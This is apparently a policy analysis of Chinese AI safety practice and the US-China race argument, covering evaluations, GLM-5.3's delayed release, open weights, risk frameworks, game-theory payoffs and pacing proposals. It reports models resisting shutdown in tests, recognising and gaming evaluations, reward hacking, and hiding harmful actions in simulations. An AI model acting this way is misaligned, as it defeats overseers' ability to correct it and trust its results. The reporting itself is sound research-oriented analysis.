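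The findings on capability were more reassuring. The model could help people find and exploit security flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, and it had limited ability to copy or improve itself. Concordia judged the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested.

The 40 per cent figure is uncertain because Concordia often found signs that the model had recognised the shutdown test as a test. The Fudan study of "evaluation faking" suggests that the true rate could be higher, since models tend to behave better when they recognise a test. The true rate could also be lower, because a model that treats the scenario as fiction may disobey more freely than it would in real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost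 no awareness of testing to nearly the American level within a few months, so this uncertainty now affects results from both countries.

DeepSeek took a risk by paying for a report it could not veto, and the report includes results that embarrass it. But Concordia published the assessment in late November, about three months after the model came out, so the findings could not have influenced the decision to release it. China Economic Review reported a count of 31 Chinese releases with published safety results, of which only nine had results available at or before launch.

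### The GLM-5.3 delay

The clearest case of a Chinese developer holding back a leading model came in August 2026. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

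Z.ai could point to a real danger. ExploitBench tests hacking ability by giving a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The score measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. The government figures below come from CAISI and, for Kimi K3, from a joint test with the UK AI Security Institute. Z.ai's figures come from the model card for *GLM-5.3*.

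| Model | Developer | Government testers | Z.ai's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 32% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | – | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | – | 78.0% |

The two columns differ by three points at most where both have a figure, which makes Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 more credible. The score more than doubled from one version to the next, although both use the same base model and all the gains came from later training. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected", but Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model on cyber tasks.

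Z.ai's delay meets the definition of restraint, since the company postponed a release because of a danger and gave rivals two more weeks to compete with it. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The strict claim that safety discussion in China never changes anything is therefore wrong for leading models as well as for children's chatbots.

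But two weeks is a small sacrifice, and the announcement also helped Z.ai, because calling a product almost too dangerous to release advertises how good it is. Z.ai had been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January, and CAISI put its market value in July at $65 billion, roughly ten times the value at listing, so it had reason to impress investors. It also promoted the model as a tool for defenders and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones.

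Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. Its model card gives many capability scores but no safeguard results, so outsiders can't use it to check what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks.

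Z.ai's licence places a lasting restriction on organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion, which must pass a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Few users, including criminals, have that much revenue, and the clause may be aimed mainly at large cloud companies that would compete with Z.ai. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such condition. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

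Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, presented the delay as its own decision. But it was among the companies in the Commerce Ministry's closed-door talks on export controls, which had begun in June, and so had a reason to show officials that it could police itself. The state made its formal proposal in October. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

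### Smaller steps at Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek

In October 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported three other steps by Chinese developers. Moonshot AI curbed the use of its Kimi models for offensive hacking, ByteDance set up a safety department, and DeepSeek described how it limits "reward hacking", in which an AI agent earns a high score by cheating on a task.

Moonshot's curb is the closest of these to restraint because it withholds something from users. It also responded to a documented weakness. In July, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported on a joint British and American test of the company's new model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

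Moonshot released the model's weights after that test. A restriction introduced in October can't change copies people had already downloaded, so it mainly limits those who use Moonshot's own service or a later model.

The risk at the time was also smaller than that finding might suggest. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model gained full control of the target program in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the figures do not show what an ordinary customer could get from those models.

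A safety department costs money, but it can restrain a company only if it has the authority to delay products. ByteDance's department should be judged by whether it ever uses such authority. DeepSeek's work addresses a real fault, since Concordia's assessment found that its August model tended to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. But even a company indifferent to safety would want to fix this, because an agent that cheats is a bad product. There is no sign that either company delayed a model as part of these steps, and it is unclear whether officials asked for any of the three steps.

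### Pledges and thresholds

The *anquan* pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 is more specific than its disputed title suggests. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the signatories agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, allow outside oversight, and support frontier safety research. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how their safety teams were structured.

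The pledge has no penalties, and the low rate of published test results suggests weak compliance with its promise of transparency. The rate is an imperfect measure because it counts models from 2021, years before anyone signed, and includes many minor ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found some improvement at Z.ai, which had shared more about how it assesses risks, though reviewers thought disclosures across the industry still fell short.

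Three Chinese companies also signed commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. These put more emphasis on thresholds, levels of risk that a developer defines in advance as too high. A threshold is a stronger promise than a pledge to test, because a company that has only pledged to test a model can find it dangerous and still release it without breaking its word.

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI filled in this missing part in 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. A "yellow line" in each area gives early warning, and a "red line" marks an intolerable risk. The lines create three zones:

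- **Green:** developers can release the model normally and continue to monitor it.
- **Yellow:** they should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it.
- **Red:** they should suspend its development, its deployment or both.

In the framework's own tests, recent models from several developers all fell in the green and yellow zones. None crossed a red line, so the framework has not yet been applied to its hardest case, in which a developer would have to stop work on a model that its competitors were also building.

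Z.ai's treatment of GLM-5.3 resembles the framework's yellow-zone response, with extra safeguards and access for selected partners. But the company has not publicly linked its decision to the framework, and no developer is known to have applied its thresholds to a release. Concordia announced in August that several models had crossed a key threshold on its monitoring platform, but no one is known to have withdrawn a model as a result.

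Neither party that wrote the framework can make a company comply with it, and the state has not done so either. ChinAI summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular simulated attacks and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

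### The argument over open weights

Most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so people in China who worry about severe misuse have to debate open release as well as safeguards. Xi Jinping supported both sides of that debate in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes him urging his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned in the speech about AI's rapid advance.

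The Straits Times reports that developers defend open release partly on security grounds, arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and run an open model for defensive work. Axios describes a case that supports this argument. When Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, was investigating a breach involving OpenAI's models, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

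Chinese laboratories also have strategic reasons to release their models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open release showed China was not as far behind as people had thought, and put Chinese technology into products around the world. The Jamestown Foundation adds that open release helps Chinese developers cope with American limits on computing power, widens the market for Chinese chips and spreads Chinese technical standards to poorer countries.

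The main safety argument against open release is that the developer can't undo it or repair a safeguard in a copy on someone else's computer. The difference between DeepSeek's results with and without guardrails suggests how much protection can be lost.

The defensive argument is good for models that are only moderately capable of hacking, because defenders control their own systems and can search them for flaws first. It weakens as models improve, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw and many organisations take months to install fixes. A two-week head start lets defenders find flaws but gives them little time to fix them, so a longer delay would fit the defensive argument better.

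Some disagreement inside companies is about money. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to Moonshot technicians, the company's research team favoured open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. ByteDance releases some models openly and keeps others closed. If more Chinese companies close their best models, the change could look like caution but have commercial motives.

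Beijing has so far leaned towards openness. Tech Policy Press infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tolerable, since they let the developers publish the weights. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported analysts' warnings that policy might soon change as Chinese models caught up with the frontier. The Jamestown Foundation thinks "tiered governance" may follow. This would be a compromise between the two sides, and its effect would depend on which models officials put in the strictest tier.

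### From companies to the army

The PLA publishes no comparable tests of its AI systems, but for some purposes it is reasonable to judge them by the companies' record. PLA units build tools on DeepSeek's models, and a fault in a model's weights carries over into any tool that uses them. If a model resists shutdown or cheats on its tasks in a civilian test, a military engineer has good reason to look for the same behaviour.

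In a civilian study, researchers including a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua University ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 language models in high-stakes situations such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's summary, many of the models chose harmful actions without being asked to and then tried to hide what they had done. Models with stronger reasoning often posed a higher risk, so an army can't assume that a more capable model will be a safer adviser.

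Safeguards are much less likely to carry over to military use. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the company behind the clearest Chinese case of restraint, trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious hacking, but a military cyber unit would want a model that agrees to hack and could retrain the weights to get one. American legislators are already concerned about a possible link between the company and such a unit. A joint report on Chinese models from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) includes an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch of the Chinese military responsible for cyber operations.

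Release decisions are even weaker evidence about the PLA. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but this does not show who in the state could use the model during that time. Companies also hold back partly because customers, investors and regulators might punish them for a disaster. The PLA has no customers or shareholders, and the CAC has no authority over it. It has other reasons for caution, such as the danger to its own troops and the party's fear of losing control, but a company's behaviour does not show how strongly these influence the army.

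Remler draws the opposite conclusion from the party's power over companies. In his view, practical friction slows the military's use of civilian technology, but a company can't legally or politically refuse the party's request for help. If he is right, a company's caution protects the public only as long as the party permits it, and doesn't protect the public from the party itself. But his argument concerns what the state could take from companies, and does not establish that the PLA is careless with what it takes.

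The companies' poor record on publishing tests is an equally weak guide to how the PLA tests its systems. The PLA could test more thoroughly than any company and keep every result secret. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the government's November 2025 white paper on arms control called for quality control and risk-response mechanisms for military AI. To know whether the PLA has and uses such mechanisms, outsiders would need test results or an account of a system that failed its tests and did not enter service.

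## What the evidence means for the race argument

The race argument can still hold despite a good deal of evidence that Chinese officers, officials and engineers worry about AI. Only two of its four premises concern what people in China think or would choose to do.

### Four premises

| Premise | Findings that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity: China would not hold back if the United States did | The 2024 nuclear statement, Z.ai's two-week delay, the refusal to sign the Seoul Blueprint | Whether Beijing would give up a valuable weapon or a leading model |
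| Safety: a Chinese lead would be more dangerous because nobody there debates safety | PLA Daily essays, defence journals, the regulators' framework, university papers | Whether the debate affects the most dangerous systems |
| Verification: nobody could check whether China complied | Foreign tests of open Chinese models | Unreleased models and everything inside the PLA |
| The lead: a country that restrains itself alone falls behind | Almost none | How large the lead is and what it is worth |

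The safety premise is that Chinese AI would be less safe because nobody in China debates safety. The reason is false, since people in the Chinese army, bureaucracy and universities name dangers and disagree about them in print. The conclusion could still be true. In several tests Chinese models have refused dangerous requests less often than American ones, and their developers rarely publish safety results. Those tests support the conclusion better than the claim that there is no debate.

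The reciprocity premise is about conduct, and one case tests it fairly directly. In 2024 Xi matched the Western commitment to human control over nuclear weapons in a narrower form, though he gave up little by doing so.

Open models make verification easier than people who make the race argument usually assume. American testers could download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own servers, but they can't do that with an unreleased model or a PLA targeting system. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as "nascent".

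The premise about the lead is a good objection to a long pause by one side but a weak one to a short delay for testing. McGuire puts the American lead at eight months. Even if no Chinese company slowed down, a six-week delay would use up about a sixth of that, while a two-year pause would use up all of it and more.

### When restraint pays

A small calculation shows how much depends on reciprocity. Suppose two governments each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the government choosing.

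| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 7 | 4 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. Restraint is better if 10*p* is greater than 4 + 3*p*, that is, if *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent should race, even though it would prefer both sides to hold back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

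Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12, because a country that gets far enough ahead could dominate the other. The expected value of racing is then 4 + 8*p*, and restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, because 12 is more than 10.

Evidence of Chinese deliberation can make restraint the better American choice in the trust dilemma. The reader in the earlier example started out thinking there was a 25 per cent chance that senior Chinese officials worry enough about losing control of AI to give something up. Suppose that worried officials would reciprocate with a probability of 0.8 and unworried ones with a probability of 0.2. The reader's estimate of *p*, the probability of reciprocation, is then 0.35. Ten independent statements that were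 easy to make raised the chance that officials are worried to about even, which would bring *p* to about 0.5, still below the threshold. If the CAC held back a leading model for six months, that chance would rise to 77 per cent and *p* to 0.66, which is high enough to make American restraint the better choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence about a rival's intentions doesn't help, because a country is tempted to race whatever its rival thinks. Enforcement could change that. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of catching a country that raced alone, and the penalty was worth 10, the expected payoff from racing alone would fall from 12 to 7. The game would then become a trust dilemma, in which evidence about the rival's intentions is useful.

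Chinese leaders face the same calculation about Washington. An adviser in Beijing who is frightened of advanced AI may still recommend racing if he thinks the Americans are unlikely to stop. Finding such an adviser shows that deliberation takes place, but not that China would restrain itself.

### What the published models add

Published models differ on which game the real race resembles. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, on the grounds that racing is so dangerous that both countries would prefer to cooperate. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries cooperate and one in which both race.

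*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". As long as that coefficient is above zero, a country that slows down alone becomes less secure, which is the race argument's premise about the lead. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would harm both countries, so it can't show whether the risk of one would be a good enough reason to slow down.

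*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues think that escaping the race would take coordination based on common knowledge of the dangers, where each side knows the risks and knows that the other side knows them too. Published Chinese discussion of loss of control could contribute to this common knowledge if American officials read it and believe it.

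Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, separate more of the factors. They assume that a country which races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and they vary how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and how costly a loss of control would be. The model produces four "worlds":

- **Safe harmony:** the expected cost of catastrophe is so high that both countries pause, whatever the other does.
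- **Trust:** both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears that the other will race.
- **Subversion:** the country in front pauses, and the one behind races to catch up.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why the severity of a catastrophe matters so much. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0. If a country races, it is sure to win but faces a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it pauses, it loses safely. Racing is then worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm of a catastrophe, so it is the better choice until a catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser still gets 0.3, perhaps through trade and access to the technology, the threshold falls to about 3.7.

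The model depends on the cost that leaders perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but the signs they cite include open letters from prominent Western scientists and a poll of Americans, which reveal little about Xi's views. TC260's growing attention to loss of control suggests that the perceived cost has risen among Chinese regulators, though not necessarily in the Politburo or the PLA. Roussel's group includes two members of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper acknowledges that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

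The models give mixed results on whether a wide American lead would make the world safer. For Roussel and colleagues, the worst races happen when the two countries are nearly level, which supports the case for a bigger lead. But a wide gap can produce subversion, in which the country behind cuts corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly finds that players who fall behind take more risk. In its game, two players who both develop safely can expect a total of 59 each. If both develop unsafely, they can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Both therefore have a higher expected total if both develop unsafely, until the risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent.

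Another model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), includes a "saviour premium", an extra reason to win when the players differ over safety. The safety premise of the race argument supplies such a reason, because someone who thinks only their own side is careful has a moral motive to hurry. Evidence of Chinese deliberation should weaken that motive somewhat. However, the model assumes two equal players, and the paper acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race.

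### The case for a lead first

In May 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the fullest recent case for keeping the United States ahead of China in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through "distillation" (training a model on another model's answers), and the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

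Anthropic gives two safety reasons for preferring a wide American lead. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks that safety talks with China, which it supports, are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. It accepts that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about safety, so it does not claim that China has no safety debate. It argues that this concern has not led to equally good practice. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations in 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

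Those figures predate two of the more encouraging Chinese cases, Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's decision to pay for an assessment it could not veto. Neither case is enough to reverse Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic's paper is less convincing in its claim that a government controlling a model with a new military capability could field it "in weeks, not years", because PLA purchase requests often allow three to six months for the development work alone.

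Anthropic's argument also includes the fear that the Communist Party would use powerful AI to automate surveillance and repression. Evidence about safety debate can't resolve that fear, because even if every Chinese laboratory tested its models perfectly, a system that reliably does what the party wants could be an excellent tool of repression.

McGuire agrees about the lead and adds that the United States and the Soviet Union achieved nothing substantial in nuclear negotiations until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened them both. Within about nine months, they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have had no such experience. McGuire also says that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. He calls the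 2024 nuclear statement sensible but doubts that it is a precedent, because he can't think of another military capability for which both countries would give up the benefits of AI.

McGuire would tighten chip controls until the American lead reaches 18 or 24 months. China might then want an agreement, since it would also limit American models that Beijing had come to fear. He says an agreement made now would be impossible to verify, but he expects China to comply with a later one because better American AI could detect cheating. His argument implies that technology might make verification possible, which makes research on it urgent whichever side is ahead.

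Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying of the May 2026 talks that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead".

The position is coherent but hard to prove wrong. Its advocates can say that the lead is still too small if China refuses to negotiate, and that pressure worked if China agrees. The position would be easier to test if they said how large a lead the United States needs before it should start to slow down.

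### Critics of the race

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with advocates of the race argument that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks they assert the value of a lead more than they demonstrate it. He asks which capabilities the lead covers, how a slightly better model becomes military domination, and how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage. He also finds the argument contradictory, because an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances would not obviously remain under the control of the country that built it.

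ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher, comparing Anthropic's policy papers to religious doctrine and accusing the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic does make one concession that critics could use, warning that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

The payoff example shows how talk could help to create a race. In a trust dilemma, each government's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to show restraint. If American politicians and executives keep saying that China will never slow down, American estimates of *p* fall and racing becomes the better choice. Chinese officials hear the same speeches and lower their own estimates, and each side then sees the other race, as it expected. In a prisoner's dilemma, criticism of race rhetoric has much less force, because both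 governments would race even if nobody talked about a race. The critics are therefore right about rhetoric only if both countries would prefer mutual restraint to winning.

Two academics who had argued against a race have moved towards the position of its advocates. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that China's progress made collaboration the rational American response. In October 2026, they still wanted a mutual deal, but argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get one. They reasoned that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

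### The same argument in China

Chinese scholars make many of the same charges against Washington. Fudan University's analysis describes the American debate as a "binary logic" of keeping the United States dominant and stopping China from catching up. According to the analysis, Washington approaches rule-setting from a position of strength and wants to preserve its lead, but has also publicly acknowledged China as a peer competitor for the first time.

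The fear of being tricked into weakness also appears on the Chinese side. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a conversation in Beijing. When told that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination, the counterpart there replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark proves little, but it matches what McGuire reports about PLA strategists.

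Individual engineers can reason the same way. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a widely read blog post about software that would soon do his job as well as he could. He said he carried on because other companies would develop their models even if he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He added that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely. An American engineer could give almost the same explanation, with different companies named.

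America's safety debate is too public for Chinese analysts to deny that it exists, but they can claim, with some evidence, that it has no effect. In September 2026, after several heads of American AI companies had called for a slowdown, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins". His government had also declined to sign the declaration at A Coruña. From this record, a cautious official in Beijing would probably put the chance of American restraint below 57 per cent.

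The comparison has limits, because Chinese critics of Washington know much more about American decisions than American critics of Beijing know about Chinese ones.

### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the whole industry for two reasons (Amodei, 2026). AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research.

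His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

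According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for a slower AI race. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, and observed that Amodei made the proposal while his own company was winning. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for the tools needed to pace development.

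Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and Chinese officials responded mainly to that request. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the essay as further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Stan points out that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy.

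Chinese researchers quoted in the Global Times made more specific criticisms. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. But they did not reject safety. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reports that Xiang wanted the major AI powers to reach a consensus on safety, and that Liu Shaoshan, a robotics research director at a Shenzhen institute, wanted people to keep control of AI's development.

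Payoffs can illustrate Xiang's objection. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to Washington but only 5 to Beijing, because it would keep China in second place. If the other payoffs are the same as in the trust dilemma, racing alone is worth 7 to Beijing. The proposal would give Washington a reason to trust Beijing, but Beijing would still do better by racing, even if it believed an American promise to hold back.

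A threat could change this if Beijing could avoid the penalty by cooperating. If throttling cut both of China's payoffs from racing by 3 points, Beijing would prefer restraint whenever it thought American restraint was more likely than not. But McGuire wants tighter chip controls whether or not Beijing cooperates, and would keep them out of the safety talks. Chinese restraint would then earn no relief, so he relies on fear of American models to make an agreement attractive. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power.

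Leicht and Singer think Beijing's rejection probably reflected the state of relations with Washington more than a permanent position, and that it could change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments discuss the idea at their September talks, starting with a shared way to define urgent safety concerns. Those talks produced no known agreement to slow down.

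Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenAI's leaders also proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Mowshowitz discusses this proposal in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

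On 6 December Amodei repeated that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he also wanted any pause to be verifiable.

Anthropic has acted more flexibly than the strict form of the race argument would suggest. The company believes that China probably won't join a pause, yet it has accepted a delay and outside evaluators without waiting for any Chinese company to do the same. The delays are not equivalent, since Anthropic postponed training for six weeks and Z.ai postponed only the release of a finished model, for two weeks. But both companies accepted a delay because of a danger, with no guarantee that a rival in the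 other country would follow.

### Whether Beijing could stop faster

The race argument assumes that the Chinese state, army and companies form a single system. That assumption can also support the opposite conclusion, because one decision by the party's leaders could then stop all of them. An American slowdown would face more obstacles. Leicht doubts that Congress would act in time, warns that the president might use competition law against companies that coordinate, and thinks that if even one major developer refused to take part, almost as much risk would remain.

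Beijing's order against buying Nvidia chips shows that it was willing to make its own companies' AI work more difficult for the sake of another goal. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that in autumn 2025 the CAC told Chinese companies not to buy chips from Nvidia, the leading American supplier. Chinese developers badly wanted these chips. According to Anthropic's paper, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

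That goal was probably not AI safety. Fudan University's analysis of a later chip offer from Washington mentions the growth of China's own chip industry, dependence on unreliable foreign suppliers, and Chinese fears of tampering and hidden back doors. The case is evidence that Beijing would sometimes trade speed in AI for something else, but it doesn't show that Beijing would do so to prevent a loss of control.

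The order was also less decisive than it sounds. ChinaFile reports that the CAC had "once again" told companies not to buy the chips, which suggests earlier instructions had not been enough. Anthropic's paper cites a press report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Renting chips abroad may not have broken the order, but it let the companies keep using chips they had been told not to buy.

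A halt to dangerous AI would be harder to carry out than a ban on buying chips, because a chip shipment is easier to recognise than a dangerous capability in a model. Asia Society argues that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and authorise action, an endorsement by national leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". A halt that covered the PLA would also need an order from the Central Military Commission.

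Central control also makes a halt easy to reverse. The leaders who stopped a programme could restart it in secret, and no Chinese court or newspaper would be free to object, so a foreign government would have good reason to ask for inspection even if the decision to stop was sincere. Central control speeds up a halt only after the leaders have decided on one, and Xi might learn late that a programme needed stopping because army officers have reason to hide failures.
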